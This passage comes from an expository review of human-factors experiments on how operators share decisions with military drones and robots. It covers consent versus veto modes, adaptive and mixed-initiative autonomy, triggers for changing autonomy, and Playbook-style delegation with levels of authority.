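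*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that isolated a single decision. The analysis covered 41 people, most of them with little or no experience of drones. In each five-minute mission, four drones photographed people on the ground. The participant had to make sure that each person was correctly labelled as friendly, neutral or enemy, and then chose a safe road for a convoy.

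In manual mode the participant supplied every label. In advice mode the machine suggested a label, and in consent mode it selected one for the participant to confirm or change. In "veto" mode the machine filed its label at once and the participant could correct it later. This corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not level 6.

| Mode | Targets correct | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Participants who chose an unsafe road |
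|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly higher, and workload and stress significantly lower, in the consent and veto modes than in the other two. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Advice helped little, probably because participants still had to study each picture and enter the label themselves.

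The machine missed two of the 26 targets in each mission and mislabelled two more. If the score covers all 26, the machine alone would have reached about 85%, so participants improved on it by only about four percentage points in the two better modes. Participants also left more of its wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy increased, most of all in veto mode. Rebensky and colleagues preferred consent for that reason and because fewer people chose an unsafe road, although a difference of one person against two is too small to support a conclusion. They also excluded six people with unusual levels of trust in the drones, and overtrust is one of the risks in question.

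*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment for the US Army that favoured management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it. In the simulation, pedestrians crossed a robot's path and the robot had to respond according to rules of engagement, the orders that govern what soldiers may do. The robot chose correctly either 60% or 90% of the time. Participants who could veto its choices got more responses right overall than the robot alone or participants who had to approve each choice. Those who had to approve each choice tended to second-guess the robot when it was reliable.

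Whether human checks improve on a machine depends on how many good decisions they spoil as well as how many bad ones they catch. Suppose the machine is right with probability r. The operator corrects a share h of its wrong decisions and wrongly changes a share f of its right ones. The team's accuracy is

r(1 − f) + (1 − r)h.

An operator who corrects 70% of a machine's wrong decisions and spoils 10% of its right ones raises the accuracy of a machine that is right 60% of the time to 82%, but lowers that of a machine that is right 90% of the time to 88%. Requiring the operator's consent forces them to judge every case, which gives them more chances both to correct and to spoil decisions. With a veto, the operator might spoil fewer right decisions, because they intervene only when something looks wrong, but they might also correct fewer wrong ones if they stop looking. The Army result is consistent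 with operators spoiling fewer decisions, and the uncorrected labels in the drone study are consistent with operators correcting fewer.

Hancock tested the delegation of firing in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while monitoring lights and gauges. In two of the conditions, a computer found and identified ground targets, then either fired the weapon itself or left that to the pilot. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they fired the weapon themselves and 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. But they flew more accurately when the computer fired, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions.

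The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated flight. When it also did the firing, only one pilot failed to report the error afterwards. However, the flights lasted only six minutes, and the pilots knew that Hancock would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but the results support this only weakly, since pilots who kept control gained half a second on a secondary task and flew worse. The harm a wrong shot could do is a better reason for pilots to keep control.

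### What operators knew

These experiments provide little evidence about awareness. Rebensky and colleagues did not measure it, and Barnes and colleagues report no awareness results for the pedestrian experiment. Hancock used a single question about destroyed targets to test whether pilots had watched the computer, but did not test whether they understood the wider situation.

The MIT team tried to measure awareness with 12 chat-window questions per session and with ratings by an expert observer. The two measures disagreed. In their 2005 report, Mitchell and colleagues dropped the questions as doubtful and relied on the observer's ratings, which suggested that the veto group understood the current situation best but was no better at predicting what would happen next. Cummings and Mitchell later reported the same pattern and statistical results in a journal article, but attributed them to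 the chat questions.

The finding is weak whichever account is right. If the awareness rating came from the observer, it was based partly on missed targets, damage to drones and time wasted at targets, which also affected the performance score. A group that performed well would therefore tend to receive a high awareness rating, regardless of what its members knew.

Mitchell and colleagues used mouse clicks, screenshots and notes to reconstruct why each drone had waited. They attributed 63% of the waiting time in the easier session, and 72% in the harder one, to operators not noticing that a drone needed them. This share did not differ significantly between levels of autonomy. The researchers had to guess at some of what operators had noticed, but they identified a problem that faster controls would not solve.

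In two other experiments, researchers froze the simulation to question participants. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, tested ten military helicopter pilots who averaged almost 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot planned the work of three drones while ground units asked to borrow them. Depending on the mission, the pilot fitted these requests into the plan by hand, chose from several workable plans, or received one recommended plan to accept or modify. Once per mission, without warning, the researchers stopped the simulator and asked the pilot to mark the drones' positions on an empty map.

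| Measure (average) | By hand | Several plans | One recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload (0 to 6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in marking drones' positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

The pilots handled requests fastest when given a single recommendation, but they were then worst at remembering where the drones were. They also drew larger areas of uncertainty around their marks, so they seem to have known that they remembered the positions poorly. Choosing from several plans was nearly as fast and preserved their memory of the positions, but took slightly more effort.

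Endsley and Kiris's work on passive decision-making would predict this pattern, but Roth and Schulte describe the results as trends that did not reach statistical significance. Part of the time saving may also have come from the button layout, since the buttons were further apart in the manual condition. The experiment did not test bad recommendations, so it cannot show whether pilots with poorer situational awareness would have accepted more of them.

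The other experiment used RoboLeader, an agent that manages a team of robots for one operator. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 people in Florida supervised a convoy of a drone, a ground robot and the participant's own crewed vehicle. They had to keep the vehicles properly spaced, change the route when threats appeared, and look for armed people and vehicles on cameras covering all sides.

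Participants did all of this by hand in one condition. In a second, RoboLeader controlled the spacing. In a third, which Wright and colleagues call fully autonomous, RoboLeader also proposed new routes, but participants still had to approve them.

| Measure (average) | By hand | Automatic spacing | Automatic spacing and proposed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
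| Awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

With either kind of help, participants found more threats and had a lower workload. The differences in awareness were not statistically significant. The freezes came every four minutes, so participants may have learned to expect them, and each session had only five questions. Wright and colleagues did not test how participants coped with a bad route from RoboLeader.

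The averages also do not show a difference between participants. Wright and colleagues split them into two equal groups by their score on a test of spatial orientation, the ability to imagine facing another direction. When working by hand, the stronger group answered 84.0% of the awareness questions correctly and the weaker group 57.4%. RoboLeader raised the weaker group's awareness almost to the level of the stronger group's, which did not improve.

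In threat detection, by contrast, the weaker group improved with each increase in automation, while the stronger group did best with automatic spacing alone and worse when RoboLeader also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled operators may have become less engaged. A second spatial test, in which operators compared pictures of cubes, showed no such pattern, so it would be too early to assign automation by test score. Still, the results suggest that a level of automation chosen for the average operator could be wrong for many individuals.

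### Different levels for different stages

A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage of a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided decisions into four stages. They favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information, and lower automation for choosing and acting when a mistake could be serious. A related proposal is to automate execution heavily too and leave the choice to the human. At the air base, this would mean that the software finds the motorboat, the operator decides which vehicle to send, and the software steers that vehicle towards the boat.

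The evidence for automating the search for information is fairly good. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment with small robots in a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. The experiment divided a patrol into three steps: spotting an object and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and selecting a response under rules the researchers had written.

When operators did everything by hand, driving and searching at the same time, they spotted and stopped for 37% of the objects. The rate was 58% when the operator identified objects and the machine did the rest, and 67% when the machine performed all three tasks and the operator could override its identifications and responses.

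The same experiment is evidence against reserving choice for people. The shared condition produced the best identifications and responses except when operators were very busy, but people helped by recognising objects, while the machine was better at choosing the response. This is unsurprising if choosing means applying a written rule to an object already identified, which a computer can do quickly and consistently. A commander deciding whether to leave the north fence open to protect the fuel pier has no such rule and must weigh one risk against another.

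People may have more to contribute to the second kind of choice. In an earlier RoboLeader experiment that Barnes and colleagues review, four robots had to trap a moving vehicle. The team succeeded 96% of the time when the operator chose the robots' final positions and the software calculated their routes, compared with 86% when the software did both. The difference was not statistically significant, but its direction is consistent with the proposal.

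The convoy experiment supports automating execution. Automating the continuous, well-defined task of keeping vehicles at the right distance produced all of the improvement in threat detection and nearly two thirds of the reduction in workload. Adding proposed routes reduced workload further but did not help participants find more threats. Giving helicopter pilots several workable plans saved most of the time that a single recommendation saved, without the loss of awareness that appeared to come with the single recommendation. Both results suggest that operators can keep a real choice while the machine does most of the other work. The meta-analysis by Onnasch's team also suggested this, but its evidence was thin.

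Execution can include a choice that nobody has noticed. The MIT veto group still planned the mission, and the computer only armed and fired at listed targets at the listed times. This looked like routine execution and helped the group get the highest scores. But when headquarters cancelled a target, firing at it was no longer routine, because somebody first had to check that the plan was still valid. If circumstances can change between a decision and its execution, the system needs to either make that check reliably or ask for approval again.

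### When time runs out

Dividing the work by stage reduces the operator's load but does not remove the limit. Suppose the 40 proposals in ten minutes at the air base are 20 sensor movements, 12 route changes and 8 choices of which vehicle to send. The operator keeps the eight choices, which take 20 seconds each, and delegates the other 32. A busy share of 0.7 allows 420 seconds of work in the ten minutes.

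| Pace of the attack | Choices left to the operator | Time they take | Time left to look at each delegated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 160 s | 8 s |
| Twice as fast | 16 | 320 s | Under 2 s |
| Three times as fast | 24 | 480 s | None |

At twice the pace, the operator can still make every choice but has almost no time to monitor the machine, so later choices may be based on outdated information. At three times the pace, the choices alone take more time than the operator has.

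Better displays can postpone this point. The helicopter pilots handled requests about a third faster when the software recommended a plan. A similar saving at the base would cut the time for the 24 choices from 480 seconds to 320, but the operator would still have only about one second for each delegated decision. Beyond that point, the operator needs help from another person or must give up some of the choices, perhaps only until the attack slows down.

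Operators who have no plan for overload may end up neglecting some of their work. Cummings and Mitchell compared two participants who became overwhelmed in the harder session. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. The comparison involves only two people, but it suggests that deliberately setting some work aside is better than attempting all of it.

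When the operator has no time to review a proposal, consent is costly if the proposal was right, and exception is costly if it was wrong. Let p be the probability that the proposal is wrong, W the cost of a wrong action and M the cost of missing a right one. For decisions that nobody reviews, exception has the lower expected cost when

pW < (1 − p)M.

If the machine is wrong one time in ten, letting it act unless the operator vetoes is better as long as a wrong action does less than nine times as much harm as a missed one. If jamming or an unfamiliar enemy raises the error rate to four in ten, that limit falls to 1.5 times.

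A veto changes this calculation only if the operator has time to use it. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target but has only 10 seconds to veto, the machine is in practice deciding alone, even if the display is clear and nothing else needs the operator's attention.

Sending a patrol boat to inspect a harmless motorboat wastes some fuel and leaves a gap for a few minutes, so management by exception is reasonable for that decision even with a fairly unreliable machine. Firing on the same motorboat could kill its crew. After their experiment, Cummings and Mitchell similarly thought that management by exception could suit reconnaissance but might not be acceptable for releasing weapons, even though their veto group had the highest scores. If each shot requires approval, some justified shots will come too late, so a commander who chooses this rule needs other defences for the pier.

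## Should the division of decisions change during a mission, and who should change it?

A division of decisions that works on a quiet night at the air base may fail during an attack, when the operator can't keep up with the same choices. Workloads also vary in practice. In field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person could supervise 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations.

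A fixed level of autonomy can suit a mission's busy periods or its quiet ones, but not both. The alternative is to change the level during the mission.

### Three ways to change the level

With adaptive autonomy, the system changes how much the machine does. The base-defence software might detect that six proposals are waiting for approval and start sending vehicles without asking. With adaptable autonomy, the operator makes the change. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of pilots adjusting an autopilot. With mixed initiative, either the system or the operator may make the change. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term "flexible autonomy" for both adaptive and adaptable systems.

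Management by consent and management by exception usually apply to a single action, but they can also apply to a change in the level of autonomy, which sets the rule for a whole class of decisions. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) recommends that early adaptive systems either ask the operator's permission to switch on automation or announce that it will come on unless the operator objects. The paper would let the system act without permission only for specific responses that protect the crew.

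### What can trigger a change

An adaptive system needs a signal that the level of automation should change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list four sources for this signal: mission events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiological state, and a model that predicts when operators will struggle. Designers can also combine these sources.

At the base, an event trigger might be a boat coming within 500 metres of the pier. Planners can match such triggers to their tactics before the mission, and operators can learn them in advance. But somebody has to foresee the event, and the trigger doesn't reflect whether the operator is coping. *Adapt and Overcome* surveyed 103 people about AI teammates in incident response and interviewed 22 of them. It concluded that the level of autonomy could change with the stage of a team's work, depending on how formal and predictable the tasks are.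 These findings are evidence of what people would accept, but they don't show how well people would perform.

A performance trigger responds to the individual operator, but reliable measurement takes time. Suppose the software tests an operator with four changes on a map and steps in if he or she notices fewer than two. An operator who notices 60% of changes in the long run would get unneeded help in 18% of tests, and one who notices only 30% would go without help in 35%. More test items would reduce both errors but delay the decision, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that performance measures already take from tens of seconds to many minutes. A test can also add to a busy operator's work.

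Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can respond faster, but as of 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the sensors were suitable for rugged field use. The signals can also be ambiguous, since a soldier's pulse may rise from fear or running as well as from too many decisions. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that researchers usually treat workload as the reason to reallocate tasks, but find it hard to define concretely.

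A system can use a model of operator performance to time changes in the division of decisions, which requires no sensors. If designers predict that operators will struggle ten minutes into an attack, the system can make the change at that point. But this treats all operators alike, and the RoboLeader convoy experiment suggested that the same automation does not suit everyone.

### What a change costs

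Adaptive systems can surprise people. An operator who does not realise that the software has started sending vehicles may wait for a proposal that never comes, or send a second vehicle to the same boat. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledged that unpredictable switching could reduce awareness further, although several simulation studies had suggested the opposite.

An adaptable system is more predictable, but the operator has to do the switching, often at the busiest moment. In the earlier example, the software proposed 12 route changes in ten minutes, and each took 20 seconds to review. Delegating them and looking at each for only five seconds saves the operator 180 seconds in ten minutes, or 18 seconds a minute. If handing the task over takes 30 seconds and taking it back takes another 30, the change saves time overall only after 60/18 minutes, or 200 seconds. In a two-minute rush,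 the operator would save time by leaving the setting alone. A prepared "play" can shorten the handover by changing many settings with one command.

Operators also have to recognise that they need help, and those who fail to notice a waiting drone may not notice their own overload. Giving operators a choice does not guarantee a better result. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much information a system gave about itself used its automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

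### Does well-timed help beat constant help?

An experiment to show that adaptation is useful has to compare it with automation that follows a fixed schedule, because almost any good aid is better than none. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a comparison by Hilburn and colleagues, who gave military air traffic controllers software that recommended descent paths for aircraft. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

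Their International C2 Journal article also reports an experiment on supervising several unmanned vehicles, which Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) later described in full in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified 20 targets that a drone had found, gave instructions to a ground robot whenever it stopped, and answered radio calls. A symbol moved on their map eight times per mission, and they had to press a key if they noticed.

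People often miss such changes. In a preliminary experiment without automation, a different group noticed 35% of them, but only 13% when the robot's status bar flashed at the same time. An alert announcing a new level of autonomy might distract operators in the same way.

The aid in the main experiment was software that identified the drone's targets. It stayed off in manual missions and came on halfway through every mission in the static condition. In the adaptive condition, the software switched the aid on at the halfway point if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. Participants received a spoken and written message when the aid was available.

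| Measure (average) | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions correct in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids significantly improved all three measures. The adaptive aid was significantly better than the static one for map changes and workload, but not for awareness questions. Each mission had only two questions after the halfway point, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The manual score of 29.7% suggests that participants often did not answer.

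The adaptive aid's advantage is hard to explain, because participants had almost the same help at the same time in both conditions. The adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as the static aid, and stayed on until the end. Leaving out the people who had not needed the aid did not change the results, so sparing them unnecessary help cannot explain the advantage. The experiment is good evidence that the aid helped, but it is weak evidence that adapting the aid to the operator made a difference.

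Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested whether it matters what triggers a change in the level of automation. Two groups supervised simulated drones, and the level changed according to performance for one group and elapsed time for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance. But the performance-based group had more changes of level, so Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up study in which paired participants would get the same changes.

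*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies of adaptive automation in industry from 2000 to 2025 and found reliable reductions in workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust was healthier when events or the operator's condition triggered the changes, and when operators could see what had changed and quickly override it. The risks include lost trust, narrowed attention and weaker retention of skills, and they arise when performance triggers the changes and the changes are opaque or badly timed.

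Operators are least able to check an automated aid when they are overloaded, which is when an adaptive system turns it on. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. When software recommended a wrong choice, their accuracy fell sharply, especially if the software was usually right (80% of the time rather than 60%). When the software only listed information about the options, its errors did not have this effect. An adaptive system might therefore do better to take over information gathering first and recommend actions only if the operator is still overloaded.

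### Sharing the right to switch

Mixed initiative could in principle combine the operator's judgement with the machine's speed. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, tested this in a simulated wilderness search. One supervisor and 200 robotic searchers looked for five missing people, each with ten belongings scattered nearby. The searchers could space themselves 30 metres apart to sweep an area quickly, or six metres apart to examine a smaller area closely. The supervisor decided whether each object they found belonged to a missing person.

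Under adaptive control, the searchers chose their own areas and began a close search around any object that the supervisor confirmed. Under adjustable control, Hardin and Goodrich's term for adaptable autonomy, the supervisor ordered every change. Under mixed initiative, the supervisor could send the searchers anywhere, but the searchers also started close searches themselves and chose a new area after finishing an assigned one.

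In an experiment with 18 supervisors, mixed initiative had the highest estimated probability of success, about 57%, and adaptive control had the lowest. Mixed initiative and adjustable control found more missing people than adaptive control, which covered almost 90% of the ground but did not concentrate on the most likely places. Switching also caused delays under adjustable control. Searchers sat idle for 18% of the time because supervisors were busy or had not noticed that the searchers had finished. Supervisors took an average of 923 simulator time steps to classify an object under adjustable control, compared with 550 under mixed initiative and 163 under adaptive control.

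This success depended partly on the simulation's settings. In an earlier experiment with 12 people, the three kinds of control did not differ significantly in how well they found missing people. Hardin and Goodrich then slowed the searchers and halved their chance of detecting objects. These changes made human guidance more valuable, but they conceded that the simulation also became less realistic. They concluded that mixed initiative needs people and machines with complementary abilities, machines that can make progress without waiting, and an interface that lets the supervisor direct many of them quickly.

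Sharing control of a single robot is harder. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, let operators alternate between steering by hand and letting the robot navigate. Their software could also make the switch. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would expect, and smoothed the difference to avoid reacting to brief delays:

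new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average.

The software treated an average error of about 0.07 metres per second as large enough to justify a switch, unless the robot was reversing. If a robot stopped, the error would be at its maximum of 0.1. Starting from zero, the average would reach 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 after one reading and pass 0.07 after 20.

Participants drove the robot through a course while doing a second task. In the simulator, they compared pictures of rotated objects. In a real building, they marked the locations of pretend victims and hazards on a floor plan.

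| Robot and participants | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 16 people | Operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated, 16 people | Software | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated, 16 people | Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6, including 1.3 by software |
| Real, 12 people | Nobody (steering by hand) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None |
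| Real, 12 people | Operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real, 12 people | Either | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1, including 3.4 by software |

In the simulator, mixed initiative was significantly faster than the other options. But the same people had produced the operator-only results seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. With the real robot, only operator-controlled switching was significantly faster than steering by hand, and mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either.

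Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to conflicts over control. For example, an operator might steer closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software measured only progress towards the next destination, so it would register the detour as poor performance and switch to autonomous navigation. The operator would then take control back. Some participants found the software intrusive and felt unable to drive freely.

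Runs also took longer when the software made more switches. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or the software may have intervened more often when someone was already struggling. Surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the system announced its switches with an alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen, so operators could know what the software had done and still disagree with it.

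The supervisors in Hardin and Goodrich's study had less reason to compete with the software. A searcher with an assigned area swept it before choosing another, and the supervisor could direct some searchers while the rest continued by themselves. Mixed initiative therefore seems more promising for dividing control of a fleet than for sharing control of one vehicle, at least until the software can recognise what the operator is trying to do.

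Neither study tested situational awareness with standard questions. The closest measure was the number of mistakes on the floor plan in the second robot experiment, and this did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

### A proposal to the pilot

Software can avoid a struggle over the controls by proposing a change in who decides what and letting the operator accept or reject it. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, built the STAR-SKY testbed to study this and other ways of sharing control. Participants work with a drone and fly a simulated Rafale fighter, striking ground targets, refueling in the air, and avoiding missiles and forbidden airspace.

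In the pilot study's reference condition, participants flew without assistance. In the manual condition, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading, so this condition is a form of adaptable autonomy. In the dynamic condition, an AI system recommended when it should take over, and participants could accept or refuse.

| Measure (average) | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
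| Performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Perceived complexity (out of 20) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

These results are encouraging but preliminary. Paul and colleagues do not give the number of participants or any statistical tests. Everyone flew the conditions in the same order, then repeated the sequence, on largely the same mission. The dynamic condition came last in each sequence, when participants had the most practice. Its AI could also fly the aircraft to the next objective, so the improvement might come from more capable automation rather than better timing.

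The pilot study provides no direct evidence about situational awareness. Participants completed SART, a self-rating questionnaire, but the published result covers only how complex they found the situation. A pilot could find a mission simpler because the AI had made it clearer, or because the pilot had stopped following part of it. Paul and colleagues also recorded heart rate, breathing and brain activity but do not report the readings. A later version could use these signals as triggers.

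### Setting authority by formula

A system could also raise or lower its authority continuously instead of switching between a few modes. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model in which a person and an AI system learn from each other. The AI's authority rises with the person's trust and with shared awareness, meaning how closely their pictures of the mission agree. It falls with uncertainty about the environment:

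rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

Maathuis and Cools apply the model to an invented cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. A human planner and an AI system have an hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test required by the law of armed conflict. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the initial rate is

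0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18.

Authority starts at 0.20 and, if nothing else changed, would reach 0.38 after one unit of the model's time. If trust later fell to 0.10 and shared awareness to 0.05, authority would decline slowly, at a rate of 0.025 per unit of time.

In the simulation, trust and the AI's authority rise during the first 30 minutes, then trust collapses and authority falls sharply. The score for the legal test is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the attack. Part of this result follows directly from the model's assumption that greater AI authority is a source of military advantage.

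The model simulates its designers' assumptions and contains no measurements of people. Maathuis and Cools consider it effective because it reproduces behaviour they would expect from military doctrine, but this cannot show that real planners would gain or lose trust at these rates, or that the rule would improve their decisions.

The published numbers also weaken the rule's main safeguard. Maathuis and Cools want authority to fall whenever uncertainty jumps. But if uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to, even maximum uncertainty would not reduce authority at the starting levels of trust and awareness, because 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 = 0.0175, which is above zero. The model also reduces authority when mental workload gets too high. As printed, however, the workload equation makes workload grow faster when the AI has more authority, while the accompanying text describes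 delegation as a relief.

A more basic problem is that the equation for shared awareness has no term for authority, so the model leaves out the possibility that people know less about a situation because a machine makes the decisions. Raising the machine's authority based on trust is also risky if the trust is misplaced. An operator with a strong automation bias would give the machine more authority while checking it less.

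Recent experiments have not filled this gap. STAR-SKY let people accept or refuse the AI's offers, but its pilot study did not vary authority according to measured trust or awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. The researchers compared visual and touch-based displays and measured awareness and workload, but did not change who made the decisions.

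## How can operators set conditions on what machines may do?

An operator can avoid some changes of authority during a mission by deciding beforehand what the machine may do and when it must stop or ask the operator. At the air base, the operator can order the drone at the start of the night to follow any small boat that comes within three kilometres of the fuel pier, instead of deciding separately for each boat. The order still applies hours later, in circumstances the operator could only guess at when giving it.

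### Five kinds of instruction

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller proposed that operators should direct uncrewed vehicles much as officers have always directed people they cannot watch. Miller distinguished five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the subordinate, human or machine, a different duty.

| Instruction | Military example | The machine's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put the enemy airfield out of use | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
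| Plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Prohibition | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid the valley if possible, or report that it cannot |
| Requirement | Pass through this staging point | Include the point if possible, or report that it cannot |
| Policy | Give some messages priority on a crowded battlefield network | Choose whatever scores best by the commander's values |

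The difference between a goal and a plan matters when a mission goes badly. If the runway still works after the attack, software with a goal should look for another way to close it, while software with a plan has already completed its task. The words "if possible" also make a prohibition weaker than it sounds. A commander who bans firing near a hospital would want the machine to hold fire whenever it could not comply, not to fire and report.

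A policy is the most abstract of the five, because it assigns values instead of specifying actions. Suppose the commander of the air base gives 10 points to watching the fuel pier, 6 to the east fence and 4 to the north fence. Ground Robot 2 is guarding the north fence and Ground Robot 3 is guarding the east. If Robot 2 goes to the pier, the base keeps 10 + 6 = 16 points of cover, and if Robot 3 goes, it keeps 10 + 4 = 14. The software therefore sends Robot 2.

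If a patrol then finds footprints outside the north fence, the commander might raise the fence's value to 7. Sending Robot 3 would now score 17 and sending Robot 2 would still score 16, so the choice would reverse. But if nobody updates the value, the software will keep leaving the north fence open.

### Calling a play

Miller and his colleagues designed software called Playbook to accept the first four kinds of instruction. It imitates a sports team's book of plays, in which a short name stands for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, where several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in many patterns, but carrying the ball forward would not count as a Hail Mary, even if it gained as much ground.

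The operator and the software must use the same definition of each play, so Playbook uses a shared task model, a hierarchy that breaks each play into smaller tasks. In a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft, the "airfield denial" play consisted of flying in, attacking and flying out, with an optional attack on air defences. Flying in consisted of taking off and then flying to one or more locations, in formation or dispersed.

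An operator who called this play had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could then leave the rest to the planning software, or open any branch of the hierarchy and give more detailed orders. If the target lay beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reported that no workable plan existed. As few as five selections could produce a plan for several aircraft.

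The prototypes accepted only plans and requirements, so an operator could not yet tell the software to stay out of a valley, for example. Miller expected that supporting prohibitions would require little more than an addition to the interface, but that supporting goals would require changes to the task model.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. They could call automated plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

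In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although their workload rose slightly. This is some evidence that a library of plays should not replace direct control, since an operator may need to steer a robot when no play suits the situation.

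The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether a participant could assign a play to one robot or to several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight, possibly because choosing how to delegate takes time and participants with eight robots had less time to spare. If so, an operator of a large force might do better with a few well-rehearsed plays than with a wide choice of commands. But RoboFlag is a game with clear rules and a visible result, so it cannot show how well plays written for one kind of battle would work in another.

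### Attaching authority to tasks

An operator who calls a play tells the machine what to do, but not how much it may do without approval. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, acknowledged that Playbook's design had largely left this out. The software made a plan and submitted it for approval before or while carrying it out.

Miller proposed describing any act of delegation by the task, the resources that come with it, and the authority the subordinate has over each. Two subordinates with the same task can have very different freedom depending on their authority over resources. An assistant who may spend $5,000 on a business trip without asking is more autonomous than one who needs approval to spend more than $100. Similarly, a military drone might be free to choose its route but not to call on a second drone.

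He suggested seven levels of authority: full, inform, override, approval, recommend, monitor and none. A supervisor could assign a different level to each part of a play. For example, authority over "overfly target", a play in which an aircraft photographs a location, could be divided as follows.

| Task | Authority | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Get an aircraft into the air | Approval | Choose an aircraft and a way to launch it, then wait for approval |
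| Fly to the target | Full | Choose the route and fly it without reporting |
| Photograph the target | Recommend | Suggest how to do it and leave the decision to the supervisor |
| End the mission | Inform | Decide what to do, do it and report |

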